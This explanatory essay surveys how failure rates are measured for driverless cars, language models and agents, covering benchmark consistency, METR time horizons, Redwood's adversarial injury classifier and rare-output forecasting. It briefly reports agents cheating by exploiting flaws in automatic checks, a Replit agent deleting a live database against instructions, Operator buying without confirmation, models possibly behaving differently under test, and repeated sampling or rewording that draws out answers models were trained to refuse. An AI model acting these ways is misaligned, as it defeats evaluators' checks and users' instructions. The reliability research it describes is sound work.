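A network can run exactly as its developers built it and still fail to recognise a pedestrian. The hardware target does not cover this failure, because no part has broken. A second standard, ISO 21448 (2022), deals with the resulting harm. Developers look for conditions that expose a weakness, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and then improve the system or restrict where it may drive. They must also search for dangerous situations not yet identified, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no common failure rate, so developers choose their own criterion. An obvious choice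 is that the car should crash less often than a human driver.

### Is "better than a human driver" the right test?

The main argument for the test is that delaying driverless cars would lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which introducing the cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years until they are much safer. The FDA makes a similar argument for accepting some uncertainty about new medical devices.

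Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who questioned the origin of aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure, doubts that counting miles driven can show that driverless cars are acceptably safe. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) argues that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. He adds that human crash rates vary widely with the circumstances, and that companies have an incentive to choose a favourable one for comparison.

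Software updates are a more serious problem for some safety measures than for others. In the first half of 2026 Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have between three and four crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance. If Waymo changed its software every month, a month with no such crashes would therefore be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the version was better than human drivers on that measure. Showing the same for deaths would take about a year and a half without one, and by then the software would have changed many times.

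Waymo pools data from all versions of its system, as researchers commonly do for other safety technology, and notes that most of the miles are recent. It says it decides whether a new version is safe enough using tests before release and a safety case, which is a written argument with supporting evidence, rather than the crash comparison. This answers part of Koopman's criticism, but the public has to rely on the company's judgment about each new version until that version has driven enough miles for a comparison.

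Koopman has also argued that a good average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Of the 39,254 people who died on US roads in 2024, 7,080 were pedestrians. If driverless cars doubled pedestrian deaths and cut all others by 70%, total deaths would fall by 39%. The cars would easily pass the test, and a regulator that looked only at the total would not notice the added risk to pedestrians. Waymo's record shows no sign of such a transfer, since its injury crashes with pedestrians are down 93%.

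Koopman also objects that society does not judge human drivers by their averages. A person who drives past a stopped school bus has broken the law, even after 20 years without a crash, and Koopman would hold a driverless car to the same duty of care.

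## How often language models and agents fail

Driverless car companies can report their crashes per mile. Language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text, do so many kinds of work that no single unit of exposure, such as miles driven, suits every task. In tests, a failure may be anything from miscounting coffee mugs to refunding the wrong amount.

### Simple questions, asked again and again

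Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that need the same skill but change the names, the order or the picture. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. Wrong answers, refusals and answers cut off by a length limit all counted as failures.

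The table shows the five best models, one from further down the ranking and the weakest.

| Model | A single answer is right | Four answers to one question are all right | Four answers to each question in a family are all right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
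| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 86% in the last column, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. GPT-6.2 Astra would manage that only 70% of the time if each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong. It does better because it gets about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time and is almost always right on the rest. These failures are systematic, so asking again doesn't help. Weaker models also have many questions that they get wrong only some of the time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model missed all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

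A model that fails on a question usually answers variants of it correctly. In most families of four variants where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. A developer who tests only one version of a question could therefore easily miss the weakness.

Different models also tend to fail on the same version of a question. Among four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that version, and 11 in total on the other three. Knight and Leveson found the same pattern in separately written programs.

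About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and many of these were near misses, such as a count off by one. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key detail had been changed. Letting a model reason for longer helped much more with symbols than with pictures. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision questions.

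The set leans towards questions that models tend to get wrong, so these numbers are not typical error rates. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five older models failed on it at least once in four attempts. The bias is probably weaker for the newest models, which came out after the researchers had chosen the questions.

The comparison with people also favours the models more than the benchmark's name suggests. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people solved. If human errors were independent, a person would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. This figure is rough, because human errors probably cluster too and nobody asked people to repeat the test. Still, it gives no reason to think the best models are less dependable than people on these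 questions overall. People did worst on logic and arithmetic, while models did worst on pictures.

Whether a refusal is a failure depends on what the model is used for. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and counting its refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. A refusal is useless when the task is counting mugs, but an agent that stops before a dangerous action has reached a safe state, as a driverless car does when it pulls over.

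### Agents on whole tasks

An agent has more ways to fail than a model answering a question. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and the car industry think about reliability and turned the ideas into 12 measures for agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks:

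- GAIA has 165 general tasks that need web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning.
- τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

They ran each task five times. They also tried five rewordings of every instruction, changed the format of the data, and injected faults, such as tool timeouts, with a probability of 20%.

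| Property | What the researchers measured | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar actions and cost about the same | low for outcomes in every model |
| Robustness | accuracy after a disturbance, divided by accuracy before it | close to the maximum for faults and new formats, uneven for reworded instructions |
| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | recent models are better calibrated, but on GAIA they are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
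| Bounded harm | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | recent models break fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The measure of consistent outcomes gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success in each would score about 0.2 on average, rather than 0.

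Predictability has two parts that can vary independently. One is whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate, and the other is whether its confidence distinguishes successes from failures. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check.

Rabanser and colleagues score agents on harm by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are, on a scale up to 1, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that committed the most severe violation in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99. They leave harm out of their overall reliability score and report it separately because an average would hide rare disasters.

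The study's main finding is that overall reliability rose far less than accuracy over 24 months of new models. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The agents coped well with broken tools but could still fail when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

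The researchers list several limits. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran the agents in only one software framework on each. A language model judged the harm. They also set most models to produce as little random variation as possible, which may make the agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. I would add that the newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and several stronger ones have appeared since.

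### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate measures of reliability will still be needed as agents become more capable, because a system can be highly capable but erratic, or limited but dependable at the few things it does. The opposing argument is that an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, even when its instructions are reworded, so developers should keep making agents more capable and separate measures will become unnecessary.

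Part of their gap comes from how they define consistency. Suppose an old agent always fails at a task and a new one succeeds half the time. Accuracy on that task rises from 0% to 50%, but expected consistency falls from 1 to about 0.2. Most users would prefer the new agent. This conflict disappears as accuracy approaches 100%. *Humanity's First Exam* found a similar pattern. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time was 80 percentage points for the weakest model and under 8 for the strongest.

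So the objection is probably right about consistency in the long run, but it is weaker on harm. Two airline agents could each succeed at 99% of their tasks, while one fails by reporting that it can't find the booking and the other by refunding the wrong customer. Only a separate measure of severity would distinguish them. How much this matters also depends on supervision. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but an unacceptable autonomous system.

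### Task length at 50%, 80% and 99% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before an agent becomes unlikely to finish it. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, not the agent. METR's main suite has 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an agent fails a task if its work does not pass an automatic check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which it should succeed half the time, called the 50% time horizon.

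Requiring success four times in five shortens the tasks considerably. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 50% and 80% horizons from METR's data. The last column extends the same curve to 99%:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99%, if the curve holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | under 1 minute |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | about 1 minute |
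| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | about 20 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | about 3 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | under 1 minute |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | about 3 minutes |

The curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls linearly with the logarithm of task length. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, and raising it from 50% to 99% multiplies them by 99. The logarithm of 99 is 3.3 times the logarithm of 4. For Mythos Preview, going from 50% to 80% success divides the task length by 5.6, so going from 50% to 99% divides it by 5.6 to the power 3.3, or about 300.

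METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could shift the result. At 99.99%, the curve gives Mythos Preview a horizon of less than a second, which is meaningless. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so the straight line does not hold near the 99% estimates. The last column is good evidence that 99% success requires much shorter tasks, but it does not reliably show how much shorter.

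Failure rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so an 80% horizon of three hours doesn't mean that every three-hour task has a one-in-five chance of failing. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the last group.

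According to Metavert, the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If horizons at every success rate keep doubling at that pace, an agent like Mythos Preview would need about ten months to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length, and nearly three years to reach 99%.

The newest models are harder to measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers estimates above that length unreliable. Some models also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these three figures a sound measurement.

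The human completion times behind METR's time horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether a model has failed such a task is a matter of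 expert opinion, so a precise failure rate is harder to define.

### One wrong runway number

Most of these measures count every failure equally, but two papers on air traffic control show an alternative. Software that turns a controller's spoken instructions into data can make many harmless errors, but a few kinds could cause a collision. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a wrong callsign can give one aircraft's clearance to another, a wrong runway number can send an aircraft onto a runway without permission, and a missed "hold short" removes an instruction to stop before a runway.

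*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) bases its weights on aviation procedures and on ratings by 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India, who judged how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of information. If a runway number has a weight of ten and a polite phrase has a weight of one, one wrong runway number lowers the weighted average as much as ten missing polite phrases. A long message with one fatal error could still get a high weighted average, so the paper also uses a nonlinear score for completeness and extra penalties.

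The main score agreed more closely than three alternatives with controllers' separate ratings of whether an output was acceptable. The correlation was 0.68, so the score captures much of the controllers' judgment but far from all of it. The weights express relative importance, not the probability of an accident, so an engineer could not enter them in a fault tree. The engineer would need to know how often the software gets a runway number wrong, and how often a pilot or controller would notice before the aircraft moved.

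### Failures in real work

Reports of serious failures rarely include the number of tasks that went well. Rabanser and colleagues mention three failures: a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These incidents show that such failures happen, but without the total number of tasks, we cannot tell whether they happen once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million.

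Companies have begun to publish success rates for ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such data with estimates on METR's scale, which measures tasks by how long they take a person. For the best models in September, the benchmark trend implied that they could complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

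The comparison probably exaggerates the gap in ability. Naam estimated the METR figures from another index of model capability, and some tasks that employees give to agents may be impossible or badly described. But real work includes such tasks, and the user is left with the failure whatever its cause. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That standard is much stricter than requiring a correct answer, and none of these figures measures the rate of serious harm.

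### Why a few hundred items cannot show one failure in a thousand

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would leave a fairly high failure rate possible. By the rule of three, the limits at 95% confidence are:

| Test | Unit | Items | Failure rate still possible after a perfect score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, corrected version | per task | 26 | 11% |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | per family of four questions | 136 | 2.2% |
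| GAIA | per task | 165 | 1.8% |
| METR's main suite | per task | 228 | 1.3% |

Counting the 544 questions of *Humanity's First Exam* separately would lower its limit to about 0.6%, but only if the questions in a family were independent. None of these rates is per step, and in a task with many steps the failure rate per step would usually be much lower.

Running each item five or six times shows whether the result varies, but not how the model handles items left out of the test. If an agent failed on one kind of task in a thousand, a test of 300 tasks would have about a 74% chance of including none of that kind.

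Mistakes in the tests also limit how low a failure rate they can measure. When Kelly and colleagues audited the answers marked wrong, about 3% looked correct or at least defensible, which is 0.3% of all answers. Grading errors at that rate hardly matter when a model fails on 2% of questions, but if the true failure rate were one in 10,000, they would outnumber the real failures by about 30 to one.

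Supporting a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes a test of 3,000 different items with no failures. Researchers can produce that many short questions if a program can check the answers. Long tasks are much more expensive. If each of 3,000 tasks took an expert four hours, attempting each one once would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

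## Training a language model to avoid one kind of harmful output

One-sentence outputs take much less effort to test than tasks that take an expert four hours. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, used such outputs in an early attempt to reduce the rate of one kind of failure in a language system towards zero. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*.

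The system read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which was not supposed to describe anyone being injured. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death, even if the sentence only implied it. The team's choice of injuries as the output to avoid was arbitrary, but they wanted a rule that ordinary people could apply and no one could write as a formula. This also ruled out a formal proof that the system followed the rule.

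### The filter and its threshold

A network trained on fan fiction generated each new sentence. A second, smaller network acted as a filter and scored how likely the sentence was to contain an injury. If the score was too high, the first network generated another, up to 100 times.

Redwood's filter rejected any sentence with a harm score above about 0.2%, whereas an ordinary classifier might use a threshold of 50%. This threw away about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but the system could write replacements. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49.3% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality. Few safety systems can discard so many good outputs with so little loss; a breast-screening program, for example, would be unusable if it recalled a quarter of healthy women.

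To test the filter, contractors labelled 100,033 new sentences. They found injuries in 2,447 of them, or 2.4%, and the filter missed two. If each sentence with an injury counts as a demand, the filter's probability of failure on demand was about 0.08%. Multiplying that by 2.4% gives a failure rate of 0.002% per sentence. The team's estimate was slightly higher, at 0.003%, or one in 33,000, because a story that tends to lead to injuries needs more attempts, and the filter can miss an injury on each attempt.

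Two misses are very little evidence for estimating a failure rate. The team calculated a 95% interval from 0 to 0.007% and warned that the true uncertainty was probably larger. One of the misses was also debatable, because the sentence only implied that someone had died by mentioning their "past life". At rates this low, the result depends partly on how the labellers interpret such hints.

### What adversarial training changed

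The 800-fold reduction, from 2.4% to 0.003%, came from the original filter and its strict threshold. The team then tried adversarial training, which means collecting inputs designed to make a model fail and adding them to its training data. They gathered about 19,000 examples. People wrote some by hand and others with an editing tool, and a language model paraphrased the handwritten ones.

| Measure | Original filter | After adversarial training |
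| --- | --- | --- |
| Injurious sentences missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failure rate | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Average time for a person to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, but the failure rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change. The difference between 0.003% and 0.002% could easily be due to chance. Detecting even a halving of the rate would require well over a million labelled sentences for each filter.

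The abstract of the final paper leaves out the 0.003% figure and reports the search times instead. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, Ziegler and colleagues propose instead measuring the failure rate on examples designed to cause failures and the time it takes to find a new example of this kind.

### The team's reassessment

In September 2022 Redwood Research reported in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the work had fallen "well short" of its target, which was a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced text describing an injury. The team also regretted the positive tone of its first announcement.

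One researcher found a blatant failure after about 40 minutes of searching, a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The adversarially trained filter gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. The filter had also learned little from the examples made with the editing tool. Even at a cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of these examples as harmless, although most examples made with the tool contained injuries.

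The team suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the style of the adversarial examples, which would make similar examples harder to produce without making the filter much safer on other inputs. Most of the examples were borderline because the contractors' instructions rewarded low scores rather than obvious injuries. The team thought that training on worse failures and retraining more often might have helped. They did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work, since their choices could explain the poor result.

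The team also questioned whether the task was a good test. The filter could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence, and a larger model would probably have understood more. But the catastrophes that worried the team most, such as an AI system hacking the computers it runs on, require skill. A system with that skill should be able to refrain easily if its training gives it the right incentives. Better comprehension of stories would therefore be weak evidence of whether a capable system would misbehave deliberately.

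### A low failure rate does not make failures hard to find

A failure rate weights each input by how often it occurs in use. Someone searching for a failure needs only one input that causes it, however rare that input is in use.

At a failure rate of 0.003%, a person reading random outputs at ten seconds each would need more than 90 hours, on average, to find a failure. Redwood's contractors needed 20 minutes without the tool because they could choose what to write. They could also write the final sentence themselves, including sentences the system would almost never have produced. Many of the failures they found may therefore have added almost nothing to the failure rate in ordinary use.

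Heavy use can also expose a failure that is hard to find by searching. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the hash of its input starts with 40 zeros. No one knows a better way to find such an input than trying about a trillion of them. But a service that handled a billion different queries a day would receive one about every three years.

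The right measure depends on whether someone is choosing inputs to cause a failure. An average failure rate suits the taxiing system because no one arranges glare to make the aircraft's camera miss signs. A low failure rate on ordinary queries gives little protection against a person who wants a harmful answer, because that person may keep trying until one appears.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

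By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion with random sampling takes three billion samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need far fewer.

Wu and Hilton used three small language models and eight kinds of random text. For each kind, they asked how often a model would choose a particular unlikely token (a word or part of a word) next. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

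One approach, called importance sampling, makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input and q(x) is its probability in the altered sample, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

estimated probability = (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the failures among n samples

Suppose a model fails only on texts that contain a certain word, which normally appears in one text in a million. A researcher samples texts so that half of them contain the word, and 100 of 1,000 samples fail. The researcher gives each failure a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 0.000002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in five million. If the researcher never discovers the word, the estimate is likely to be zero.

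The other approach can work without a failing input. It records the model's internal values just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the researcher counts how many would produce the rare token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Engineers take a similar risk when they multiply the failure rates of two shutdown channels, because the channels may not fail independently.

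Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was the more accurate of the two approaches and that both beat ordinary sampling. But they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known answers, which nobody would have in practice. They did this partly because many of the estimates were zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining internal values gave estimates that were too high. They added a third method, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

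P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

Each level is a step closer to the failure. If one in ten cases passes each of nine levels, the probability of failure is one in a billion, but a researcher can estimate the probability of passing each level from a modest sample.

The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating the risk of a catastrophic failure is usually safer than underestimating it, although a large enough overestimate could lead to a safe system being rejected.

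These experiments are far from real use. The models have at most four layers, the inputs are random strings, and the "failure" is a single token that a developer could simply block. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used methods from physics to extend the work from single tokens to complete outputs. It estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, and described the field as "still in its infancy".

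### The same question can get different answers

Wu and Hilton's models always chose the most likely next token, so the only randomness came from the input. Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so they may later comply with a request they once refused. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests.

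| Model | Harmful requests answered when the model always takes the likeliest token | Answered at least once in 10,000 random tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid 10,000 tries per request, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the answers. They sampled from an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures.

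They also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. The 19% is for the most harmful of 25 rewordings, so it is not typical.

The smallest estimates are hard to verify. The researchers checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm a rate of one in a million. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could outnumber the real failures, as with benchmark grading.

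### Forecasting from the worst queries in a small test

A developer may test 1,000 queries before releasing a model that will receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare behaviors at the larger scale from the smaller test. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

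They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher probability. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many kinds of data, the theory predicts that the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.

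In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third at each further step:

| Number of queries | Worst query's probability |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or one in a million |
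| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·¹⁹, or about 6.5% |

A developer could therefore predict failures even after seeing none in the 1,000-query test. Also, over many queries, the chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query's chance is low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of a harmful output from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method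 that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250.

The new method underestimated the figure in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure covered up to 500,000 queries. Those that started from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce the information in more than half of its answers.

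Angell and colleagues made this kind of forecast more practical by estimating p from varied harmful answers instead of one fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easier test because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and because the random split would almost always have put versions of the same request in both groups.

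### Where the forecasts would break

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same mixture as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that mixture or people who adjust their requests after seeing the model's answers. The forecasts could suddenly become wrong if a new group of users arrives, or they could be wrong if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

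The straight line can also miss failures that have a different cause. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none of these, in which case the ten highest scores would contain no information about the phrase. A million later queries would include about 20. A flight simulator that leaves out a rare kind of icing has the same weakness.

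Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to billions of queries. Going from 1,000 to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation, but their tests covered at most a few thousandfold. In one of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further. They suggest updating the forecast with real queries after release, which would show whether the line still fit. For a harm that must never happen, the developer would have to act on the rising probabilities before the first failure.

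## How reliable AI would have to be where one action could cause a catastrophe

Human drivers are often careless, yet Americans drive about 100 million miles for each road death. Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, supposed that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, so that only one decision in 10 billion is fatal. That is several hundred thousand times better than Redwood Research's injury filter, Vance's example of a very good neural network. Vance made similar estimates for other activities:

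| Activity | Failures | Chances to fail | Rate per chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | one death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Flying an airliner | a handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights | 100 per flight | 1 in a billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | one death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |
| Shooting | 500 accidental deaths a year | 10 billion rounds a year | 1 in 20 million |
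| Serving at McDonald's | about ten racist outbursts a year | 70 million customers a day | 1 in 2.5 billion |

(Vance also wrote the driving and flying rates as percentages, with one nine too many in each.)

The numbers of chances in the first three rows are guesses. For driving, 100 decisions a mile is nearly one a second at 30 miles an hour. Equally safe drivers would have a failure rate of one in 100 million if only one decision a mile could kill someone, and one in a trillion if they made 10,000 small adjustments a mile.

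Some readers replied that a driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, because a later decision can correct most mistakes. One recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes. If so, the crews of 40 million two-hour flights would make 800 million errors a year, almost all of them harmless. Others partly credited the engineers who made roads and cars safer, and the tools and training that made surgery less deadly. An AI system with similar safeguards could make mistakes far more often than once in 10 billion decisions, as the networks in Waymo's cars almost certainly do.

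Another reader asked why the shooting figure leaves out suicides and murders. Vance answered that deliberate killing is less like error than like misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. But guns killed more than 48,000 Americans in 2022, almost 100 times Vance's figure for accidents. An accident rate would be just as incomplete a measure of the risk from an AI system that might do harm on purpose.

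### Comparisons with refineries and reactors

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil, compares the risks of AI with those that other industries accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for now, published the essay, but the views are the author's own.

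| Risk | Level |
| --- | --- |
| One hazard at a well-run US refinery kills someone | accepted at about 1 in 10,000 a year |
| NASA loses a crew | accepted at 1 in 270 per mission |
| An atomic bomb ignites the atmosphere | the physicist Arthur Compton would have quit the bomb project above 3 in a million |
| AI causes human extinction | 5–10%, the median estimate in a 2023 survey of AI experts |

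Even 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Together, these would reduce a 5% risk to between one in 2,000 and one in 20,000, still at least 17 times Compton's limit. The engineer accepts that the comparison is loose. The survey figure is a total for the whole field, while the refinery figure is for one hazard in one year, and neither accounts for AI's benefits.

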